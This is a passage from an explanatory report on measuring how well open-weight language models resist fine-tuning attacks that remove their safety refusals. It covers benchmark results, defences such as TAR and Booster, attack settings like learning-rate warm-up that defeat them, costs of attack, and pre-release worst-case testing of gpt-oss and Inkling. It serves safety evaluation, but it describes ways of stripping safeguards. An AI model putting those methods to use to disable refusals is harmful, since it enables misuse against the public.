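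Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74. Among the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct ended at 0.90, but the attacks account for only part of that, because it had scored 0.64 before any tampering.

After hyperparameter tuning, the attacks were about equally strong. The average score across models was 0.84 for the most effective form of jailbreak-tuning, 0.82 for full-parameter fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. The other three attacks with harmful data averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. In the tests of PATCHER, by contrast, LoRA looked almost harmless at one learning rate and highly effective at another. Some reported differences between attack methods may therefore come from how well the testers tuned each one. Running several attacks is still useful, because the strongest attack on average was the strongest for only 14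 of the 21 models.

Selection bias probably doesn't explain these high scores, even though the benchmark uses the same score to pick the winning trial and to report its result. If individual StrongREJECT scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the average over 313 requests has a standard error of about 0.017. The best of forty equally harmful models would then score about 0.04 too high. That could change the ranking of two models with similar scores, but it is small compared with a worst case of 0.86.

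#### The effect of the capability constraint

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen3-8B and picked the most harmful version, regardless of capability. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%. Guessing gives about 10%, because most questions have ten options. The model still got a high StrongREJECT score, because a detailed and confident answer can score well even when it is wrong.

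The limit affects the result too. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20% instead of 10%, harmfulness rose further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models. A tester can report results for the most harmful model at each of several limits, so that readers can use the one that matches the loss they expect an attacker to accept.

Low capability can also make a model look resistant. After the harmful attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.76, while the eight-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, 12% and 10% of the time. Most of the difference came from the smaller model's vaguer, less convincing answers, so its lower score does not show that its safeguards were stronger.

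#### TAR's partial gain

TAR did best of the published defended models. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the 0.88 scored by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the undefended reference. But before any attack, TAR answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the reference.

Part of that loss comes from answer format. The TAR model did not give the required letter in 22% of its answers, and the automatic marking counted those answers as wrong. When a language model graded the answers instead, accuracy rose to 24%, still far below the reference.

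This makes TAR's gain hard to interpret, because a less capable model tends to score lower on StrongREJECT even when it complies. Lower capability doesn't explain the whole difference, since after the harmful attacks the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, while the reference refused 10%. TAR therefore seems to have made refusals somewhat more durable, but it reduced capability more than most developers would accept.

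The search may also have missed TAR's known weakness. Hossain and colleagues allowed constant or cosine learning-rate schedules, but their list of settings doesn't include warm-up, which was part of the schedule that Qi and colleagues used against TAR. If warm-up was outside the search space, none of the forty trials could have tested it, and TAR's true worst case may be higher than 0.76.

Results differed for CRL, a defence that trains the model to group its internal representations of harmful requests together. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the CRL model scored 0.26 on average, against 0.35 for the reference. After the harmful attacks, both averaged 0.85. CRL may help people who customise a model innocently, but it gave almost no protection against deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards.

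#### Seven defences rebuilt from their papers

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models each and attacked the resulting models in the same way. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune, which fine-tunes only the neurons linked to refusals, left the average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

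T-Vaccine and CTRL, which rewrites training data to make it cleaner, cut the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet average harmfulness after the attacks was still at least 0.70. A capability constraint based on a defended model's 8% accuracy would exclude almost no attacks, as with TAR's mathematics scores.

Some of these failures are weaker evidence against the original methods than others. Hossain and colleagues raised SDD's learning rate to forty times the published value because SDD had little effect at the published rate in their tests. They couldn't confirm that RSN-Tune worked even against harmless fine-tuning, with either their own version or the original code, so the sweep is little guide to how a working version would withstand an attack. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning on the data used for CTRL caused similar damage, which suggests that the data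 or the training settings were at fault.

### Tuning the defence as well as the attack

A developer might object that the attacker got forty trials while the defence had to use its default settings. Hossain and colleagues tested this objection with Booster and TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR whose simulated attacker takes one step instead of 64. They first created a weak attack, limited to 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. With batches of 16, this attack used at most about 20 harmful examples.

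They used 40 trials to search for the best weak attack on each undefended model, then 30 trials to find the defence settings that best withstood that attack. Since the chosen defence might suit only that attack, they searched again for the best weak attack on the tuned defence, and for the best attack at full strength.

Under the weak attack, Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The benefit was smaller elsewhere, with Booster reducing harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base Llama-3-8B and TAR-V reducing it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also made the defences less damaging in five of six cases. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 8 percentage points after tuning, compared with 14 before.

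Under the full-strength attack, every score was at least 0.82, with or without tuning. The tuned Booster version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 in one test and at least 0.82 in the other. Both tests included a search over hyperparameters, so the difference came from the limits placed on the attacker. A developer who reported only the 0.07 would be reporting the result of a careful search, but only for an attacker who trains briefly on about 20 harmful examples. Those limits fit a fine-tuning service better than they fit downloaded weights.

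Tuning was still worthwhile because it improved protection against the weak attack with less loss of capability. It also makes the failure under the strong attack more convincing, because poor default settings are no longer a likely explanation. The result is weaker evidence about the original TAR than about Booster, since TAR-V's one-step simulation leaves out most of what distinguishes TAR.

### What TamperBench still holds fixed

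A sweep is also a fixed protocol, but with a larger set of attacks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) calls a guarantee "attack-relative" if it covers one attack procedure, and requires a guarantee for a family of attacks to hold for every member. An attack procedure includes the optimiser, the learning-rate rule, the choice of which parameters to train and any random sampling, so anything a benchmark fixes for all its attacks limits the family of attacks it tests.

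TamperBench tested longer training but not training on more data. Every fine-tuning attack got 1,350 examples, and the harmful examples all came from the same collection. In batches of 16, one pass over the 1,350 examples (an epoch) takes 85 steps. The search allowed runs of up to 1,024 steps, although the listed settings also fix the number of epochs at one. The training program Hossain and colleagues used normally lets a step limit override the number of epochs. If it did so here, the longest runs at that batch size went through the same examples about twelve times.

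A side experiment suggests that more harmful examples would help the attacker. Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 harmful examples and another 70 with 3,000. The best score was about 0.63 with 64 examples and about 0.70 with 3,000. The main benchmark used 1,350 examples, so its scores might rise a little with a larger dataset.

The optimiser was always AdamW, except in another 70 trials of the same side experiment, which could also use plain stochastic gradient descent or AdaFactor, a variant of Adam that needs less memory. The best attacks still used AdamW and were no stronger than before. This is reasonable support for AdamW as a default against an ordinary model. But the experiment attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no defence that makes training harder, and the optimiser matters most against defences that do. The trials also did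 not include Muon, which had some success against the weaker settings of SpecDef. The experiment therefore does not justify leaving out other optimisers when testing a defence that makes training harder.

The models were also mostly small, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues ran 30-trial sweeps on two larger ones, using LoRA and 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. The larger models were no more resistant in these cases, but tests on two undefended models can't show whether a defence would work better at that scale. The benchmark also covers only safeguards based on refusal, so its results don't apply to filtered pretraining data.

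TamperBench reports high harmfulness, so these restrictions do little to weaken its main finding. They would matter much more if a defence did well. A score of 0.10 would mean only that forty trials with AdamW, no warm-up and 1,350 examples from one source had found no strong attack. The next tester could try the obvious alternatives, such as another optimiser, a warm-up, or more data from other sources.

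### What a wider search costs

Casper and colleagues say that exhaustive testing takes a prohibitive amount of compute, and that nobody yet knows in general which attack settings a test needs and which are redundant. The compute required depends heavily on how many models the tester has to cover.

TamperBench limits examples to 2,048 tokens. If every example were that long and all forty runs lasted 1,024 steps, training an eight-billion-parameter model at the processor prices used earlier would cost about $210 for one kind of attack, or $1,700 for all eight kinds of fine-tuning. The 299 random trials needed to find a region that fills 1% of the search space would cost about $1,600 for one attack. For a 70-billion-parameter model, these costs would be roughly nine times as high. The estimates exclude the cost of scoring the models, and inefficient use of the hardware could multiply them. However,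 most examples are much shorter than the limit, which would reduce the cost.

A developer preparing to release one model with eight billion parameters could therefore run many more than forty trials, and so could many attackers. A benchmark that ran 299 trials for each of the eight attacks on 21 models would need more than 50,000 runs, so its organisers have good reason to keep the search narrow. That reason doesn't apply to the developer of a single defence.

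Extra trials are most useful where knowledge of the defence suggests a weakness, such as TAR's sensitivity to warm-up, because a particular combination of six settings is hard to find by chance. Random trials are still useful for finding weaknesses that nobody expected.

Software can also save compute by stopping unpromising runs early, a technique called pruning that Akiba and colleagues built into Optuna. But an attack with a long warm-up changes the model very little at first, so a rule that compares harmfulness after 50 steps might stop the kind of run that defeated TAR. Testers who prune should let a random sample of the rejected runs finish, to check whether the rule is removing strong attacks.

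The cost of a search is informative even if the search finds nothing. The research group FAR.AI reports the cost of searching for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives costs of about $58 and $278 for two models, and more than $14,200 for two others on which the search never succeeded. A tester of fine-tuning defences can report a failed sweep in the same way, along with the search space and the number of trials, since $1,600 spent on one learning rate would be much weaker evidence that the defence holds than $1,600 spent across the whole range.

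## Judging a robustness claim and using it in a release decision

A finished sweep produces dozens of attacked models, each scored for harmfulness and capability. The people who decide whether to release the model may see only one sentence summarizing the results. That sentence can easily be stronger than the runs justify, even if every measurement is correct.

### Rewriting "resists fine-tuning"

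In this invented example, a developer announces that a new eight-billion-parameter model "resists fine-tuning". The developer fine-tuned it in a single LoRA run of 500 steps on 1,000 harmful examples. The model's StrongREJECT score rose from 0.04 to 0.12, well below the developer's limit of 0.30.

The announcement doesn't give the score of the undefended reference model after the same attack, so the attack may just have been weak. The developer tried only one learning rate and one seed. Readers can't tell whether the defence made the model less capable, or whether anyone who understood the defence tried to break it. "Fine-tuning" also includes full-parameter training and much longer runs, which nobody tested.

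An outside team begins by repeating the developer's attack on the undefended model. That model scores only 0.16, so the original test could hardly have revealed a difference. Two engineers who have studied the defence then run 40 trials on each model, using LoRA or full-parameter fine-tuning, up to 10,000 harmful examples and up to 5,000 steps per run. They discard any result with less than 90% of the undefended model's original MMLU-Pro accuracy. The most harmful remaining version of the defended model scores 0.58 on fresh requests. Ten more runs with the same settings and new seeds score

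0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52 and 0.55

The evidence now supports a claim like this one:

> Two engineers who knew the defence made 40 attempts to remove the safeguard, using LoRA or full-parameter fine-tuning with up to 10,000 harmful examples and 5,000 steps per attempt. Their most harmful model scored 0.58 on StrongREJECT and kept 92% of the undefended model's MMLU-Pro accuracy. Ten repeats of that attempt with new seeds scored from 0.08 to 0.55. Four of them exceeded our limit of 0.30, after about 2,000 steps. An equal search on the undefended model reached 0.85, and all ten repeats exceeded the limit after about 100 steps. Before any attack, the defence lowers MMLU-Pro accuracy by 4%. We tested no modifications other than fine-tuning.

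This is much less reassuring than the announcement, but the defence still deserves some credit, because the attack needs about twenty times as many steps to succeed and fails more often than it works. "Resists" should become "slows". *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* describes the effect of its own defence, BECON, in the same way. In its experiments with different attacker learning rates and numbers of epochs, harmfulness rose under the more aggressive settings. The paper's theory predicts this, because the defence's effect on training speed shrinks as the attacker takes more steps or larger ones.

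Critics of defences can overstate their results too. Li and colleagues conclude that existing immunization methods cannot reliably protect models, but they tested only four, mostly on image models. Their attacks are strong evidence against those four and a reason to doubt similar methods, though an untested method might do better. Zloczower and colleagues are careful about VAA on Zephyr, the one combination that withstood their attack. They note that the attack ran for only three epochs, so they can't say whether the combination would withstand a longer one.

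### Five summaries of the same runs

A tester could summarise the invented results in at least five ways. The last row of the table relies on the assumption that harmfulness in the strongest run rose linearly from 0.04 to 0.30 over the first 2,000 steps, then linearly to 0.58 by step 5,000.

| Summary | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten repeats | 0.28 | The average outcome of one attempt |
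| Worst case | 0.58 | The most harmful usable model found |
| Share of repeats above 0.30 | 4 in 10 | How often an attempt works |
| Cost to reach 0.30 | About 2,000 steps, when it succeeds | How much training a successful attempt needs |
| Area under the curve, divided by its length | 0.33 | Average harmfulness during the strongest run |

The mean is below the developer's limit, although four attempts in ten exceed it. As with TAR's 28 attacks, an average can hide the result an attacker would keep. It also matters what the tester averaged. Hossain and colleagues picked the strongest of 40 trials for each kind of fine-tuning, then reported a mean over the different kinds of malicious attack as a rough guide to how much searching an attacker might need. By this mean, Qwen3-4B looks noticeably safer, at 0.76, than its base version, which has had no later training and scores 0.84. The worst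 cases are closer, at 0.85 and 0.89, so an attacker who tries every method gains little by choosing the base version.

For deliberate misuse, the worst case matters most of the five, but it depends on how thoroughly the tester searched. It also doesn't show how many attempts an attacker would need.

The share of successful runs can be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. If 40% of attempts work, the average is 2.5. Ten repeats are too few to measure this precisely, because the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 12% to 74%, or from about eight attempts to fewer than two. The share also depends on the threshold for success, and only two of the ten repeats exceeded 0.50. Testers should calculate the share from repeats of one attack, because the share across a whole sweep falls when the sweep includes more settings that have no chance of working.

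Dollar costs are easier to compare with what an attacker can afford. At the processor prices used earlier, and with 4,096 tokens per step, a full run of 5,000 steps costs a little over $3. An attacker who pays for 2.5 full runs spends about $8, whereas getting the undefended model past the limit costs less than seven cents. The defence multiplies the cost more than a hundredfold, but $8 would deter hardly anybody. Finding the right settings in 40 trials might cost another $130, unless somebody has already published them.

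An estimate of how many steps an attack needs should also account for the runs that never reached the threshold. The 2,000 steps in the table come only from the four successful runs and leave out the six that were still below 0.30 after 5,000 steps. If all ten had failed, the tester could report only that each attempt needed more than 5,000 steps.

The area under the curve reflects both how harmful the model became and how soon, but it depends on where the tester stops. The strongest run averages 0.33 over 5,000 steps but 0.17 over the first 2,000. An attacker can keep the most harmful checkpoint, so a long safe period at the start of a run doesn't make the final model safer.

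### TamperTest and models that lose their capability

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, use an area of this kind to rank models by a single number. Their attacker tries to recover hazardous biology knowledge. At step t of the attack, safety S(t) is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Capability C(t) is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The tamper resistance integral is

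TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) × C(t) dt

where T is the length of the attack. The published formula leaves out the division by T, but the reported scores are evidently averages, since all are below 1.

The integral uses the product of the safety and capability scores at each step because the developer needs a model that is both safe and capable. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but has no capability for the first half of an attack, then is fully capable but unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. The integral gives zero, which is right because the model was never safe and capable at the same time. A model also scores higher if it fails at step 400 than if it fails at step 50.

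The drawback appears when the attack itself ruins the model, because the integral treats that collapse as a defensive failure. An undefended model that answers 70% of the hazardous questions correctly throughout an attack and has a general capability of 0.65 scores 0.30 × 0.65, or 0.195. A second model, with a self-destruction defence that drops it to the level of guessing on everything as soon as the attack begins, scores 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.188. TamperTest ranks the second model slightly lower, although its attacker ended up with nothing useful and the other attacker got a capable model with hazardous knowledge.

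Measuring the attacker's gain reverses the ranking. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. If both models comply with every request, the undefended one scores 0.70 and the ruined one 0.25. Even 0.25 overstates the danger, since it comes entirely from guessing.

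Dahlgren and Muhamed's choice follows from their definition, under which a tamper-resistant model should lose little general capability during an attack. A developer who wants customers to adapt the model has reason to worry about capability collapsing, but harmless fine-tuning is the way to check for that. Capability lost during a harmful attack mainly affects the attacker, while any lost before the attack matters to the developer because every user gets the weaker model. The integral mixes these two losses. Dahlgren and Muhamed let users weight safety and capability differently, but that doesn't show how much capability was lost at each stage. A reader needs the capability score at release as well as during the attack.

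TAR, for example, came last of the eleven models, with a score of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Its average capability was 0.144 and its average safety 0.917, which means it answered only 8.3% of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would give about 25%, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. TAR probably deserves a low rank, since other testers found it badly damaged before any attack, but the integral alone can't show how much of the damage the attack caused.

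The score also depends on how capable a model is to begin with. If an undefended model has the same accuracy x on hazardous and general questions, it scores x(1 − x), which is highest when x is 0.5. A model with an accuracy of 0.5 therefore scores 0.25, while a stronger one with an accuracy of 0.8 scores only 0.16. This may help explain why the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored higher (0.334) than the one with 4 billion (0.284).

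Small differences in the ranking are weak evidence that one model is more robust than another. The best of the three defended models used latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity while it learns to behave safely. It scored 0.321, against 0.316 for what Dahlgren and Muhamed call the undefended baseline. That baseline was Llama 3.1, whereas the defended models were versions of Llama 3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. Halving the attack's batch size changed the baseline's score by 0.022, more than four times the defended model's lead. Each test used only 100 questions, and every attack ran for 500 steps at the same learning rate, so the scores can't show which model would do best against an attacker who tunes the settings.

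### gpt-oss: measuring the most dangerous version

Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that somebody could remove the refusals and tried to find out how dangerous the model would then be. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether adversaries could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Under OpenAI's risk framework, a model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

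For the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers instead of having it imitate examples. Rewarding compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without damaging general ability. For biology, they also trained the model to search the web and to solve specialist problems, such as finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles.

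The biology results show why testing the released version would have been misleading. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, though it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of their four biology tests and lower on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored below o3 on the puzzles, and specialised training produced no clear improvement.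 Every model failed completely in simulated computer networks unless it received hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area, and the company released the weights.

Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, though often by a small margin. But they didn't fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was. This lends some support to the conclusion that releasing gpt-oss added little risk.

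It doesn't strengthen the conclusion about High capability, which depends on how well OpenAI attacked its own model. The company had an unusually strong team and tried several other methods in cybersecurity, none of which added more than four percentage points. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools were simple. They also didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. A comparison with o4-mini, which had learned from more biology data and did about equally well, suggests that restoring them would have made little difference. Outsiders can't judge the search as they could the rewritten claim above, because OpenAI didn't publish the length of the search.

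### Inkling: comparing risk with models already available

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the much larger Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of testing: internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The outside testers included FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

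Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that the company tested versions of the model with refusals suppressed to estimate what it could do without its safeguards. The company could have learned little about this from ordinary refusal tests. Inkling scored 98.6% on a StrongREJECT test where higher is safer, and the eight other models compared scored between 98.0% and 99.8%. The card also recommends separate filters, but an attacker can leave them out.

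The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful capabilities easier to use. This assessment is broader than a comparison of test scores, but harder for outsiders to check. Neither document gives the assumed attacker's budget, the number of fine-tuning runs or the modified versions' scores. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and running the uncompressed version takes at least two terabytes of GPU memory, so the small budgets that suffice for eight-billion-parameter models don't carry over directly.

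### Choosing the question for a release decision

OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both asked how dangerous their models could be made, while tests of TAR or Booster measure whether a safeguard holds. The two kinds of test can give opposite results. A weak model may lose all its refusals in ten steps and still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. A very capable model may become extremely dangerous once its refusals fail, even if that takes thousands of steps.

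Dombrowski and colleagues connect the questions through the "safety gap", the increase in effective dangerous capabilities when someone removes the safeguards. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.70 on hazardous questions and complies with 5% of dangerous requests at release and 95% after fine-tuning. Its effective dangerous capability (accuracy times compliance rate) rises from 0.035 to 0.665, a gap of 0.63. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the safeguard may have held, the model may have had little dangerous knowledge, or it may never have had a working safeguard. A decision-maker therefore needs the values before and after the attack as well as the difference.

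It makes sense to first measure how dangerous the model is after a strong attack. If its capabilities stay well below the level the developer considers unacceptable, the developer doesn't need a durable safeguard to prevent that kind of harm. Refusals may still matter for lesser harms, such as harassment or fraud, and for users who weaken them by accident. If the attacked model reaches the unacceptable level, the decision depends on whether the safeguard can withstand the attackers the developer is worried about. The invented defence above, which costs about $8 to defeat, would not justify releasing such a model. The developer could instead keep the weights private and offer access through its own servers.

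A poor attack gives false reassurance on either question, because it makes the model look less dangerous and the safeguard look stronger.

Comparing each model only with those already available can also let risk build up over successive releases. If each new open-weight model scores three points higher on a dangerous-capability test than the best one before it, ten releases raise the highest score by 30 points, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Thinking Machines Lab likewise considers not advancing the most dangerous capabilities available to be important but not enough. It hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify moving from restricted access to open weights.

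People can also weaken safeguards without any training, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports, so fine-tuning tests cover only part of the risk of releasing a model.
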